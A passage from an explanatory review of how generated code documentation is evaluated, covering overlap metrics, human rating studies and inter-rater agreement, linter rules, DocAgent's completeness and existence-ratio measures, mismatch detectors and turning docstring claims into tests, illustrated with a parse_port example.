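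Carefully written references don't solve the problem if they serve a different purpose from the generated text. Robinson and Kummerfeld also used a small dataset by Su and colleagues, in which people had written and validated each reference individually. Those references explain a method's role in the larger project as well as what it does. METEOR's correlation with ratings of informativeness was −0.09 and BLEU-A's was 0.07. SIDE had the highest correlation of all the measures, at 0.45, but it was trained only on Java. On a set of Python summaries, its correlation with ratings of adequacy was 0.10.

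### Different references give different winners

In *References Matter* (2025), Casola, Liu and colleagues investigated how much the choice of reference affects the results. They studied summaries of news and other general texts rather than code, because datasets with several human summaries of each document already exist for such texts. One dataset has 11 summaries for each of 100 news articles.

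The team picked one human summary per document at random, scored every system against those references and ranked the systems. They repeated this 100 times and compared the rankings. With BLEU and ROUGE, the agreement between rankings was very weak to moderate, and some pairs of rankings were even negatively correlated. Measures designed to capture meaning produced more consistent rankings. A researcher using BLEU could therefore judge a different system to be best just because a different person had written the references.

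The team also scored the human summaries against each other. They averaged only 25 to 29 out of 100 on one version of ROUGE-L, although they should have scored well if they were all good answers. The scores of the best- and worst-scoring human summaries of the same article often differed by more than the scores of competing systems.

The effect may differ in size for code. A one-line docstring can vary less than a summary of a news article, and conventions such as starting with "Return" make docstrings more alike. But the cause is the same, and most code datasets lack the extra references needed to reveal the effect, although BLEU can accept several at once.

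### What researchers still use

Overlap measures remain the default, although their weaknesses have been well known since at least 2021. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (Farjana, Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026) reviewed 29 studies from 2020 to 2025 that prompted language models to describe code. Of these, 22 reported at least one overlap measure. Only 3 used an embedding or another learned measure of meaning, always alongside overlap scores, and 2 used SIDE. About 57% of the studies from 2025 still relied mainly on BLEU, ROUGE or METEOR.

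Overlap scores are easy to reproduce, and researchers need them to compare new results with older ones. It is harder to say whether the scores led these studies to wrong conclusions. About half of the studies also used human raters or an LLM judge, and the review classes the agreement between these judgments and the overlap scores as strong in about 43% of those studies and weak or inconsistent in the rest. In one of the weak cases, which evaluated commit messages (descriptions of a change to the code), people judged messages written by language models to be the best in 78% of comparisons, even against messages written by developers, although the models' messages had only a modest advantage in BLEU and ROUGE scores.

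The review also describes an experiment in which researchers altered programs without changing their behaviour. Like Candidate A, the models' summaries of the altered code could keep high overlap scores and still misdescribe what the code did.

Most of this evidence is about short descriptions. In the review, 21 of the 29 studies tested functions or methods, and both sets of human ratings cover summaries of single Java methods. The evidence therefore gives little basis for applying the correlations to a repository wiki.

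### What a similarity score is good for

A similarity score is most useful for comparing two versions of one generator on a large test set, where many of the errors on individual summaries cancel out in the average. The references and the software must be the same for both versions, and developers should treat a difference of less than 2 points as no difference. An embedding is a better choice than BLEU for this comparison. At the price Robinson and Kummerfeld report for voyage-code-3, scoring the more than 90,000 methods in Funcom's test portion would cost only about 18 cents. They suggest using embeddings with an LLM judge during development and human raters for the final evaluation.

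Haque and colleagues recommend that researchers keep reporting corpus BLEU so that readers can compare new papers with earlier work, and add SentenceBERT for individual summaries. The BLEU scores are only comparable if researchers state exactly which version they used.

Very high overlap scores on long docstrings can indicate that the references were in the model's training data, so measuring overlap is a simple way to find such cases. A match on a short, conventional phrase is much weaker evidence, since two writers could easily produce the same five words.

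Low scores can help a team find problems in its existing documentation. When a generated docstring differs sharply from the existing one, the generated text may be wrong, the existing comment may be outdated, or the two may just use different words. A person can review those pairs first. This would catch Candidate B, which gives the permitted range that the developer's docstring leaves out. It would miss Candidate A, so texts with high scores still need checking against the code.

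## Ratings by developers and researchers

Researchers decide whether to trust BLEU, SIDE or an embedding by comparing its scores with human ratings. In a rating study, raters read documentation, usually with the code beside it, and score it on one or more scales. They don't need a reference, so they can credit Candidate B for parse_port with being accurate. How useful their ratings are depends on what the raters know, what they can see and what they are asked to rate.

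### Designing a rating study

*When CONTRIBUTING Files Fall Short* (Zheng, Zhou and Tan, 2026) compares the CONTRIBUTING files of 20 projects with four revised versions of each, using most of the usual safeguards. A CONTRIBUTING file tells newcomers how to set up a project, change its code and submit the change. The same language model wrote all the revisions. One version of each file came from the team's own system, ContribAlign, which gathers facts from the repository and checks some of them, and the other three came from simpler methods.

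Researchers first decide which code or projects to include. Zheng and colleagues chose 20 repositories in a range of programming languages from 94 candidates. *A Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models for Code Documentation Generation* (Dvivedi, Vijay and colleagues, 2024) used 14 pieces of Python code from projects known for excellent documentation, which should make the original documentation harder to beat. In their experiment on prompting, Kruse and colleagues dropped a harder third function because people in a trial run struggled with it and went far over the time limit. Time limits like this lead researchers to choose short code that people unfamiliar with it can understand quickly.

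Zheng and colleagues recruited ten graduate students with software engineering backgrounds who had never contributed to the projects. Their unfamiliarity with the projects was useful because the files are meant for newcomers. Each student assessed all five versions for each of four repositories, and two students independently assessed each repository.

The students rated correctness, usefulness, beginner-friendliness and completeness from 1 to 5. Only accurate and useful content counted towards completeness. Each student used a copy of the repository to check whether the files and commands mentioned in the text existed.

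Some studies replace general impressions with a checklist. Dvivedi and colleagues gave a function's documentation one point each for a clear purpose, parameters with their types, return values, exceptions and additional notes. The human docstring for parse_port would get two points out of five, for its purpose and return value. A checklist makes raters more consistent, but they can easily tick an item just because the text mentions it. A rater who didn't check the code could give Candidate A the point for exceptions, although the error it describes never happens.

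Raters may also have opinions about AI writing, so Zheng and colleagues removed the names from the five versions and shuffled them. They also deleted the original file from the students' copy of the repository. Raters may still have been able to recognize the originals by length, because across the 94 candidates the originals averaged 535 words and the revised versions averaged between 661 and 782. Hoang and colleagues also hid the names of the systems when they compared CodeWiki with a rival wiki generator, DeepWiki, but they used only three raters and three repositories.

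Finally, the researchers have to measure agreement and combine the marks. Zheng and colleagues used Kendall's tau, a measure of rank correlation, to compare the two students' orderings of the five versions of each file. The median for each of the four qualities was between 0.71 and 0.80, so the students usually ranked the versions similarly. The team then averaged the two marks. In other studies, the raters discuss their differences until they agree on one mark, which removes the disagreement from the data but may let the more confident rater prevail.

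### Why raw agreement misleads

When nearly all the texts get high marks, two raters will often agree by chance, so their raw agreement (the percentage of identical marks) can be high while kappa is low.

Suppose two raters each mark the same 100 docstrings as good or poor. They disagree on 12, and the first rater marks 6 of those as good. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Nearly all rated good | Half rated good |
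|---|---|---|
| Both say good | 86 | 44 |
| Both say poor | 2 | 44 |
| They disagree | 12 | 12 |
| Raw agreement | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 85% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.18 | 0.76 |

In the first case, each rater says "good" 92 times. Chance agreement is therefore 0.92 × 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.853, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) = 0.18. Each rater marks eight docstrings as poor, but they agree on only two. If the study aims to find bad documentation, these raters are unreliable despite agreeing 88% of the time.

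The two authors who rated the texts for Dvivedi and colleagues had almost exactly this level of raw agreement, disagreeing on 21 of 180 ratings (11.67%). The paper treats this as evidence of reliability but does not report kappa. On all five quality scales, the median rating across the study was the highest available. The published percentages are not enough to determine whether kappa was low or fairly high.

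Lower raw agreement can be better evidence of reliability when raters are less likely to agree by chance. In *Using Large Language Models to Document Code* (Guelman, Xavier and Leal, 2024), two raters gave the same mark only 64.6% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.55. Their marks were spread across the scale, and the two figures imply that they would have agreed by chance on only about 21% of the comments. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), which tests whether coding agents follow a project's rules, shows the same effect. Two people audited 150 of its automatic checks. They agreed 98.0% of the time on one question, with a kappa of 0.72, and 96.7% of the time on another, with a kappa of 0.93.

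When there are very few poor texts, one or two disagreements about them can change kappa a lot. The basic version of kappa also counts a difference of one point as heavily as a difference of three, although 80% of the disagreements in the 2024 study by Guelman and colleagues were between neighbouring marks. Publishing the full table of counts would let readers see both effects. Researchers could also add texts with known errors, so that raters have something to disagree about.

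### The main studies

Guelman, Leal and colleagues (2026), in *On the Quality of AI-Generated Source Code Comments*, repeated the earlier study with newer code. Diggs, Doyle and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for Legacy Code Modernization*, asked specialists about comments on old code that few programmers can still read.

| Study | Texts rated | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dvivedi and colleagues, 2024 | 84, for 14 pieces of Python | 2 authors | 88% raw |
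| Guelman and colleagues, 2024 | 709 Java comments | 2 authors | kappa 0.55 |
| Kruse and colleagues, 2024 | docstrings for 2 Python functions | 20 professionals, 30 students | none reported |
| Diggs and colleagues, 2024 | 919 MUMPS and 671 assembly comments | 4 and 5 specialists | 0.65–0.89 and 0.12–0.22 (intraclass correlation) |
| Guelman and colleagues, 2026 | 415 Java comments | 2 authors | kappa 0.54 |
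| Zheng and colleagues, 2026 | 100 CONTRIBUTING files | 10 graduate students | 0.71–0.80 (Kendall's tau) |

The agreement figures use different statistics, so a higher number in one row doesn't mean that the raters agreed more.

Dvivedi and colleagues compared the original documentation with texts from five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard, Llama 2 and StarChat. They concluded that every model except StarChat matched or beat the originals. The two GPT models clearly led in completeness, but all the models except StarChat were about as accurate as the originals. The study used 14 pieces of code and two raters from the research team, so it can reveal large differences but is too small to rank similar models.

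In the two studies by Guelman's team, raters scored how equivalent each generated comment was to the original. A 4 meant that the generated comment conveyed the same information, a 3 that it needed minor changes to do so, and a 2 that it needed major changes. The raters also labelled some of the 4s "4+" because the generated comment added useful information. They had to know which comment was the original because the scale measured how far the generated one was from it.

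| Mark | 2024 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (equivalent) | 45.7% | 58.8% |
| of which 4+ (better) | 22.4% | 27.7% |
| 3 (minor changes) | 24.0% | 21.4% |
| 2 (major changes) | 21.2% | 17.1% |
| 1 (lowest mark) | 9.2% | 2.7% |

In the 2026 study, 58.8% of the generated comments were rated equivalent, including the 27.7% rated better. The other 41.2% needed changes or were unusable.

The raters in both studies judged comments from the same version of GPT-3.5, on code from the same three projects, so a better model can't explain the improvement. In 2026, the team replaced the 6% of sampled originals that either rater thought inaccurate, which can account for at most 6 of the 13 points by which the share rated equivalent rose. The meaning of the lowest mark also changed, from "definitely not equivalent" to "entirely incorrect". The rest of the change probably comes from differences in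 the code or in how the raters used the scale. Because a figure like 58.8% comes from one sample and one pair of raters, it is a poor estimate of how often a language model matches human documentation in general.

Both studies also found that BLEU gave lower scores to the comments people liked best. In the 2026 study, comments marked 4 or higher had a median BLEU of 18.9, while those marked 1 had a median of 25.9. The better comments contained extra information that wasn't in the originals, which lowered their BLEU scores. ROUGE-L matched the human marks better, with a rank correlation of 0.49, compared with −0.28 for BLEU.

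Kruse and colleagues had participants write their own description of each function before generating one with GPT-4, so everyone had thought about the code before rating the result. For the harder function, texts from participants' own prompts scored 2.84 out of 5 for avoiding unnecessary information, while those from the prepared prompt scored 4.68. Students accounted for most of the difference. Among professionals, none of the differences between the two kinds of prompt was statistically significant, although each group had only ten professionals.

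### Specialists and legacy code

Diggs and colleagues studied two old languages that rarely appear in this research: MUMPS, developed in the 1960s for medical records, and the assembly language of IBM mainframes. Four language models wrote comments for individual lines of real programs. Nine reviewers then rated both these comments and the original ones, without treating the originals as the standard. The four MUMPS reviewers had more than 16 years of combined experience with the language, and some of the five assembly reviewers had worked with mainframes for decades.

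| Quality | Top mark (4) | Bottom mark (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | everything stated is true | everything stated is untrue |
| Readability | well written | unreadable |
| Completeness | covers all essential functions of the code | covers none of them |
| Usefulness | helps an expert understand the code | helps nobody |

Reviewers mark truth and readability separately, so they can record that a comment is clear but false. The usefulness scale is more debatable. A comment scores 3 if it helps an average programmer and 4 if it helps an expert, so the scale favours information that experts lack, which may not be what a new maintainer needs.

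On MUMPS, the reviewers found all four models' comments more readable than the originals, and GPT-4 Turbo's comments averaged 9.1 out of 10 for truth. The results were worse on assembly, where the highest model average for truth was Llama 3's 6.53, against 7.31 for the original comments.

The assembly marks are also much less reliable than the MUMPS marks. The study measured the consistency of the reviewers' average marks using the intraclass correlation, where 1 means complete consistency. It was 0.65 to 0.89 for MUMPS but only 0.12 to 0.22 for assembly. Diggs and colleagues suggest that the specialists, despite their experience with assembly, had trouble defining what makes a good comment.

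### What raters know about the code

A rater who sees only a function may be unable to tell that its comment leaves something out. In one example from Guelman and colleagues, a one-line Java method stores a setting called fixedInput. The generated comment said that the method sets whether the input is fixed, which looks reasonable from the code. The original comment explained that the setting controls whether the program returns −1 for unknown text keys or runs faster with an undefined result for them. The raters gave the generated comment the lowest mark, but only because they could compare it with the original.

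The reverse can also happen, and may have happened when the programmers in Haque and colleagues' study marked down a reference containing a detail they could not confirm.

People who already know a project can rate its documentation. In *CIAO*, De Luca, Santilli and colleagues (2026) generated architecture documentation for repositories and had 22 contributors review the text for a repository they had worked on. The contributors generally found it valuable and broadly accurate, but criticised the diagrams and the deployment descriptions. A contributor can recognise a wrong explanation of a design decision that a stranger would accept. But contributors can also fill gaps in the text from memory, so they are less suited to judging whether a newcomer could follow it. Few projects can supply several such raters, which makes agreement between them harder to measure.

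*A-SAW* (2026), which also concerns architecture documents written by an agent, recruited 13 practitioners: seven architects and six engineers. Their professional experience ranged from under one year to over three. The rubric covers the documents' structure but not whether the decisions they record are correct. Recent studies do include professionals, but this sample is small and includes people in their first year of work.

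### Whether raters notice errors

Programmers miss many errors even when they can see the code. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers saw a short function with its docstring and judged whether an assertion about the function's result was correct. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition and stops the program if the condition is false. The participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

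Some assertions came with a plain-language explanation. Overall, explanations did not improve participants' judgments. Low-quality explanations made participants less accurate than good ones did, but raised their average confidence from 3.99 with no explanation to 4.25. This is some of the best evidence that fluent text can make people less careful.

Assertions are harder to read than docstrings, so the figures may not apply directly to docstrings. If they did, a rater given 100 docstrings, 10 of them false, would approve about 67 of the 90 true ones and 5 of the 10 false ones. About 7% of the approved docstrings would be false, a small improvement on the original 10%.

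Documentation ratings give less clear evidence of whether fluency sways raters. In the study by Dvivedi and colleagues, ratings of accuracy correlated with ratings of understandability and relevance at about 0.7 to 0.75. Raters may have assumed that clear text was accurate, or the better models may have written text that was both. Readers don't always favor fluent text. Participants in the experiment by Kruse and colleagues complained about long prose explanations that took time to read and added little. But they also rated the generated text for one function as helpful, even though fewer of them correctly answered one of the questions about that function's code after reading it.

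Tiredness may add to the problem. In a small pilot, Kaufman and Murali found that participants began to lose focus after ten items. The two raters in the 2024 study by Guelman and colleagues each compared 709 pairs of comments, presumably over many sessions.

### Better than a weak original

In *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (2026), developers found generated documentation more useful than the human-written originals for understanding and editing code. Such a preference is less impressive if the originals are poor, and Diggs and colleagues warn that the human comments in their own datasets are not necessarily good.

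*Large Language Models are Qualified Benchmark Builders* (2025) used an automatic classifier to detect comments that did not match their code. The classifier flagged 15.05% of the human references and no more than 4% of the comments from any of six language models. It can make mistakes, and may be less likely to flag generated comments because their style is regular, but the result is consistent with the other evidence that collected references are often faulty.

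The ratings from Zheng and colleagues show why it is not enough to judge documentation simply as "better". The table compares the original files with two of the revised versions. For the simple revision, the model received the original file, the project's README and basic details about the project.

| Version | Correctness | Usefulness | Beginner-friendliness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
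| Original | 4.00 | 2.65 | 2.85 | 2.53 |
| Simple revision | 3.60 | 3.55 | 3.60 | 3.53 |
| ContribAlign | 4.48 | 4.55 | 4.33 | 4.33 |

The simple revision scored higher than the original on three of the four qualities and on the average of all four, but lower on correctness. A team that looked only at the average would replace a short, mostly accurate file with a fuller one that contains more mistakes. ContribAlign scored higher than the original on all four qualities, although its lead in correctness was not statistically significant. Raters preferred ContribAlign in 33 of 40 assessments and the original in one.

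Generated files can also repeat errors from a weak original. The file for A-Frame, a tool for building virtual reality websites, told newcomers to look for tasks labelled "help wanted (hard)", but the repository had no such label. All three simpler methods repeated the advice. A rater who compared their output only with the original would have missed this error, but the students could check the repository.

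Raters judged 27.7% of comments "better than the original", so a model can often improve on what developers happened to write, but those comments aren't necessarily exemplary. A rater could prefer a docstring for parse_port because it describes both parameters, even if it still omits the ValueError.

### Why researchers still depend on ratings

Ratings are still needed despite these weaknesses, because researchers validate most automatic measures against them. Karaman and Akarsu acknowledge that nobody has compared the automatic quality scores behind their dataset with human judgments, so it is unknown whether a score of 7 reflects what developers value. Researchers also use human ratings to check language models that score documentation. In one study reviewed by Farjana and colleagues, a model's scores correlated with human scores at 0.590 to 0.839. Han and colleagues tested their LLM judge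 against three raters, and DoGBench, by Liu and colleagues, draws on reviews by project maintainers.

Ratings become outdated as models improve. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) set out to use the 6,253 evaluations collected by Roy and colleagues, but found the summaries too unlike the output of modern models. Some contained a placeholder where the old system had failed to produce a word. The researchers built a new set of 1,163 summaries in Java and Python instead.

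Robinson and Kummerfeld point out that raters report how good a summary seems, which is probably a good proxy for whether it helps with development but never a perfect one. This limits validation against ratings, because a measure that matched the raters exactly would also repeat their mistakes, including any failure to notice false statements.

Inconsistent ratings also make it hard to judge automatic measures. In theory, a measure's correlation with a set of average ratings cannot exceed the square root of the ratings' reliability. In the study by Diggs and colleagues, ratings of the assembly comments had reliabilities of 0.12 to 0.22, so even a perfect measure of quality would reach a correlation of only about 0.35 to 0.47. The highest correlation they found between any automatic measure and the human ratings was 0.34. The ratings on the assembly code were too inconsistent to show whether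 a measure was any good, although Diggs and colleagues concluded that the automatic measures were inadequate.

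## Checking documentation against the code by program

A program that applies fixed rules gives the same docstring the same score every time, so it avoids the disagreements that make human ratings noisy. It also costs almost nothing to rerun whenever the code changes. However, it is hard to find rules that a program can apply and that still measure something readers care about. A program can easily check that a docstring has the right sections, but checking that its statements are true is much harder. Some of the most promising methods do this by running the code.

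### Required sections

Yang and colleagues evaluate DocAgent, their documentation generator, partly with a completeness score. A program first parses the source file into a syntax tree, a representation in which functions, parameters and statements are separate objects. It uses the tree to work out which sections each docstring needs. A function with parameters needs an "Args" section, one that returns a value needs "Returns", and one with a raise statement, Python's instruction for signalling an error, needs "Raises". Some public functions also need a usage example. The program then looks for these sections in the docstring and calculates a score from 0 to 1:

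completeness = required sections present / required sections

For parse_port, the basic requirements are a summary, "Args" and "Returns". The developer's one-line docstring has only a summary, so it scores 1/3. The following docstring scores 3/3.

```python
"""Return the port number.

Args:
    text: The text.
    default: The default.

Returns:
    The result.
"""
```

The program checks only that each section is present, so a description of the return value that is false or says only "The result." gets as much credit as one that correctly explains when the function returns the default.

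This docstring also gets full marks without mentioning the ValueError. int() raises the error, and parse_port itself has no raise statement, so the program doesn't require a "Raises" section. To catch the omission, it would have to determine which errors every called function can raise, including functions in third-party libraries.

Linters, which check source files for rule violations without running them, have the same limitation. pydoclint, a linter for Python docstrings, compares the documented arguments with the function's arguments, the documented return type with the declared one, and the "Raises" section with the raise statements in the body. Ruff, a popular linter from Astral, has adopted some of these rules in preview. Astral's *docstring-missing-exception (DOC501)* describes one that flags a docstring if it omits an exception the function raises explicitly. This rule would miss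 the ValueError omitted from parse_port's docstring, because the function doesn't raise it explicitly.

A related rule can flag a docstring for correctly documenting an exception. Astral's *docstring-extraneous-exception (DOC502)* gives the example of a function that divides distance by time. Its docstring correctly lists a ZeroDivisionError, but the rule flags the entry because the function has no raise statement. If a developer added the missing ValueError to parse_port's docstring, the rule would flag that too. Astral acknowledges that developers may often want to document such exceptions. An evaluator who counted linter warnings as faults would therefore mark down the one docstring that warned callers about bad input.

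Linters are better suited to standardisation. The rules in numpydoc's *Validation*, for a docstring format common in scientific Python, cover the order of sections, capital letters, full stops and missing descriptions. One rule requires a summary to start with a command such as "Generate" instead of "Generates", but the sample configuration exempts summaries that start with "Process", "Assess" or "Access" because these commands also end in "s". The rules can detect a return value with no description, but they would accept an uninformative description such as "The result.", which has the required capital letter and full stop.

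### Format checks in a code editor

Format checks can also reveal faults in the software around a model. *Copilot Evaluation Harness* (Agarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2024) tested a coding assistant in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor on methods from public repositories. The assistant had to return each method with a docstring inserted. The tests checked whether the file still had valid syntax and whether the docstring had the correct format, including a description, the function's name, its arguments with their types, and its return value. The table shows how often the format was correct.

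| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 83% | 87% | 87% |
| JavaScript | 100% | 100% | 55% |
| TypeScript | 79% | 86% | 65% |
| Java | 93% | 80% | 64% |
| C# | 89% | 75% | 67% |
| C/C++ | 94% | 77% | 38% |

GPT-4 was the strongest model overall but scored below GPT-3.5 in Python and TypeScript. Among cases that only one of the two models passed, Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more likely to tidy the code while documenting it. In one case, it wrote the more detailed docstring but failed because it also added types to the function's signature, and the task required the code to stay unchanged. An explicit instruction not to change the code improved results by between 5% in C++ and 11% in Java.

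In another case, the editor misidentified a C++ function called get_colour_at, so the prompt requested documentation of its return type, Vec. GPT-4 followed the instructions and failed the check by documenting Vec, while GPT-3.5 ignored them and documented the function. The failed check led the team to a bug in the editor's code. A low format score can therefore reflect the prompt or the software as much as the model's writing.

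### DocAgent's results

Yang and colleagues tested DocAgent on 366 functions, methods and classes from nine Python repositories. DocAgent works in dependency order, documenting the functions that a piece of code calls before documenting the code itself. It uses several copies of a language model in different roles. One decides what background information is needed, another finds it, a third writes the docstring and a fourth reviews it. The researchers compared DocAgent with plain prompting, in which a model saw only the code to be documented, and with a code-completion model that filled in the docstring.

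Besides completeness, the team measured truthfulness and helpfulness. They measured truthfulness by the existence ratio, the share of the code items named in the docstrings that really exist. For helpfulness, GPT-4o scored the summary, the description and the parameter descriptions separately from 1 to 5, using a rubric and examples for each. The next section covers how reliable such LLM judges are.

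| System | Model | Completeness | Helpfulness | Existence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocAgent | GPT-4o mini | 0.934 | 3.88 | 95.74% |
| DocAgent | CodeLlama-34B | 0.953 | 2.35 | 88.17% |
| Plain prompting | GPT-4o mini | 0.815 | 2.95 | 61.10% |
| Plain prompting | CodeLlama-34B | 0.724 | 2.16 | 68.03% |
| Code completion | CodeLlama-13B | 0.314 | 1.51 | 45.04% |

DocAgent with CodeLlama produced nearly all the required sections and had the highest completeness score, but the judge gave their content low ratings for helpfulness, well below those for plain prompting with GPT-4o mini. Parameter descriptions were a weak point for most systems. Even DocAgent with GPT-4o mini scored only 2.71 for them, compared with 4.32 for summaries. The completeness score doesn't reflect this weakness, because a description such as "default: The default" gets full credit.

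DocAgent also had an advantage on completeness because its instructions to the writing model list sections such as "Args", "Returns" and "Raises", which the checker looks for. A plain prompt with the same list might narrow the gap.

The team also ran DocAgent in random order to test whether order mattered. With GPT-4o mini, the helpfulness score fell to 3.44. The size of the drop is uncertain because the paper gives the original score as 3.88 in its tables and 3.69 in its text.

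### Names that do not exist

The existence ratio is aimed at one kind of false statement, a reference to a function, class or attribute that the model has made up. A language model first lists the repository's own code items that a docstring mentions, leaving out Python's built-in types and common outside libraries. A program then looks up each name in a map of the repository:

existence ratio = named items that exist / all named items

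With GPT-4o mini, DocAgent scored 95.74% and plain prompting scored 61.10%. Plain prompting did not show the model the rest of the repository, so the model had to guess at names that DocAgent could look up.

The counts printed in the paper do not reproduce these ratios. For DocAgent with GPT-4o mini, the table lists 265 verified names out of 305, which is 87%. For plain prompting with the same model, it lists 366 out of 347, which is impossible. The error is probably in the "verified" column, because each published ratio matches a whole number of names out of the extracted total to two decimal places (third column below). This is very unlikely to happen by chance in all five rows.

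| System | Names extracted | Real names implied by the ratio | "Verified" in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocAgent, GPT-4o mini | 305 | 292 | 265 |
| DocAgent, CodeLlama-34B | 600 | 529 | 354 |
| Plain prompting, GPT-4o mini | 347 | 212 | 366 |
| Plain prompting, CodeLlama-34B | 488 | 332 | 366 |
| Code completion, CodeLlama-13B | 131 | 59 | 338 |

Even accurate ratios are weak evidence of whether a docstring is true. Candidate A for parse_port falsely states that out-of-range numbers raise an error, but it passes because it names nothing that doesn't exist. A version that specified a ValueError would also pass, because ValueError is built into Python. The ratios also don't measure whether a docstring's claims about real items are true. If a docstring said that parse_port calls a certain function, the name would count as correct as long as that function existed somewhere in the repository.

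Invented names are also not the most common error, at least in short comments. Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024), in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, sorted the false statements in comments that GPT-3.5 wrote for Java methods into four types:

- **Wrong intent.** A comment said that a method accepts any compression method on a certain list. The developer's comment said that it supports only four of them.
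- **Invented reference.** A comment mentioned a method called addOption, which the relevant classes did not have.
- **Missing context.** A comment said that a returned object contains start and end locations. The object's class, which the model had not seen, has no such fields.
- **Misread code.** A comment said that a method throws an exception if a parameter is not positive. The code in front of the model returned NaN ("not a number") instead.

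The existence ratio would catch the invented reference but probably none of the other types of error. Missing context and misread code were the more common types, and Candidate A's mistake is a misreading of the code.

### Detectors that look for contradictions

A more general approach is to give a model the code and the docstring and ask whether they are inconsistent. Researchers usually report such a detector's precision, which is the share of flagged docstrings that are wrong, and its recall, which is the share of wrong docstrings that it flags.

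Asking a general-purpose model directly whether documentation matches the code produces far too many warnings. Xu and colleagues tried this on the 1,991 functions they collected for DocPrism. GPT-4.1 flagged 82% to 91% of them, depending on the language, and the open model LLaMA 3.1 70B flagged 90% to 97%. Many warnings were about details the documentation left out. Documentation is normally shorter than the code, so a model can nearly always find something missing.

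DocPrism therefore separates three kinds of mismatch. In a direct mismatch, the text contradicts the code, as Candidate A does. In an over-promise, the text describes behaviour that the code doesn't have. In an under-promise, the code does something that the text leaves out, such as raising the ValueError in parse_port. The model fills in a form that covers each kind in turn, and a program then discards the under-promises. Giving the model a separate place to report omissions keeps most of them out of the other two categories.

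With this form, LLaMA flagged 17% of the functions, at a precision of 0.63. The researchers checked only flagged functions, so they could not calculate recall for the full set. On 52 Python functions they had labelled in advance, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.22 with ordinary prompting to 0.77, although DocPrism flagged only about seven of them.

Another option is to train a model specifically to detect mismatches. C4RLLaMA, a version of CodeLlama, was trained on a Java dataset that Panthaplackel and colleagues built from project histories. They paired each old comment with the next version of the code, then labelled the pair inconsistent if the developer had changed the comment along with the code and consistent if the comment had stayed the same.

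Both the "inconsistent" and "consistent" labels can be wrong, because a developer may reword a comment without changing its meaning, or change the code and forget to update the comment. Panthaplackel and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that 26% to 28% of the "inconsistent" labels and 8% to 12% of the "consistent" ones were wrong. The inconsistent pairs are also artificial, since the old comment and the new code never appeared together in the project.

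Xu and colleagues show that a tool's precision on the dataset can drop sharply on code from real projects. On samples from the dataset, C4RLLaMA had a precision of 0.83, slightly better than DocPrism's 0.78. On 500 documented Java functions from real projects, C4RLLaMA flagged every function, and its precision on a sample was 0.08. DocPrism's precision fell less, to 0.58.

*CASCADE* tests whether detectors respond to the actual mistake in a docstring, using docstrings that developers later corrected. Each time a detector flagged the faulty version, the researchers checked whether it accepted the corrected one. C4RLLaMA accepted 41% to 48% of the corrections, depending on how the text was fed to it. DocChecker, another trained detector, accepted at most 2%, because it flagged nearly everything. Flagging nearly everything can give a detector very high recall even if it can't tell a true docstring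 from a false one.

Detectors also struggle with generated comments. Kang and colleagues tried nine existing measures, including BLEU, SentenceBERT, DocChecker and direct questions to GPT-3.5, on 141 comments written by GPT-3.5. None had a statistically significant relationship with the comments' accuracy. With so few comments, the study could have missed a weak relationship, but a measure that was good at finding errors should have shown a significant one.

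Detectors that check one narrow kind of statement do much better. Xu and colleagues cite RustC4, which extracts constraints such as number ranges from Rust documentation and compares them with the code. Its precision is above 0.95. A similar tool for Python could compare "between 1 and 65535" in Candidate B with the condition in parse_port, but it would have nothing to check in a docstring that gave no range.

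### Turning statements into tests

The most direct way to check a statement about behaviour is to run the code. Candidate A claims that parse_port raises an error when the number is out of range. A developer can write that claim as a test:

```python
def test_out_of_range():
    with pytest.raises(Exception):
        parse_port("70000")
```

The test passes only if the call raises an error. The function returns 8080 instead, so the test fails, which shows that the statement is false. Candidate B implies that parse_port("70000") returns 8080, and a test for that result passes.

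Writing such tests by hand would take too long for a large evaluation, so researchers have language models write them. A failed test then no longer proves that the docstring is wrong, because the model may have written a bad test. Suppose the model reads "use default unless the result lies between 1 and 65535" in a docstring and writes a test that expects parse_port("kumquat") to return 8080. The test fails with a ValueError. The docstring doesn't specify what happens when there is no result to compare with the range, so the failure reveals a real gap, but the model also guessed the expected value.

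Kang and colleagues use statistics to handle unreliable tests. Their dataset covers 180 public Java methods, with one comment per method from each of three language models. They checked the 540 comments against the code, the methods it called and the developer's own comment, and counted a comment as inaccurate if it contained any false statement. About a fifth of GPT-4's comments were inaccurate, a third of GPT-3.5's and half of StarCoder's. Current models are much stronger, so these rates are probably out of date.

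The testing method first has GPT-3.5 list the testable claims in a comment in the form "when this condition holds, the method does that". The model then writes three tests for each claim. Its prompt includes the method's name and arguments, how to construct the needed objects and some example tests, but omits the method's body because the model might otherwise test what the code does instead of what the comment describes. A program runs the tests and ignores any that do not compile.

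The method assumes only that accurate comments lead to passing tests more often than inaccurate ones do. Suppose 80% of tests pass when the comment is accurate and 60% when it is not. By Bayes' rule, each pass multiplies the odds that the comment is accurate by 0.8/0.6 = 1.33, and each failure multiplies them by 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. If the odds start at 2 to 1, two passes and two failures reduce them to 2 × 1.33² × 0.5² = 0.89, or a probability of about 47%. Taking logarithms turns this into a simple score:

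score = passing tests − w × failing tests

The weight w is the number of passes needed to cancel out one failure, about 2.4 in this example. (The paper prints the formula for w upside down, but the experiments set w directly, so this does not affect the results.) In practice, the best results came from weights above 10. This makes sense because one false statement was enough for a comment to count as inaccurate.

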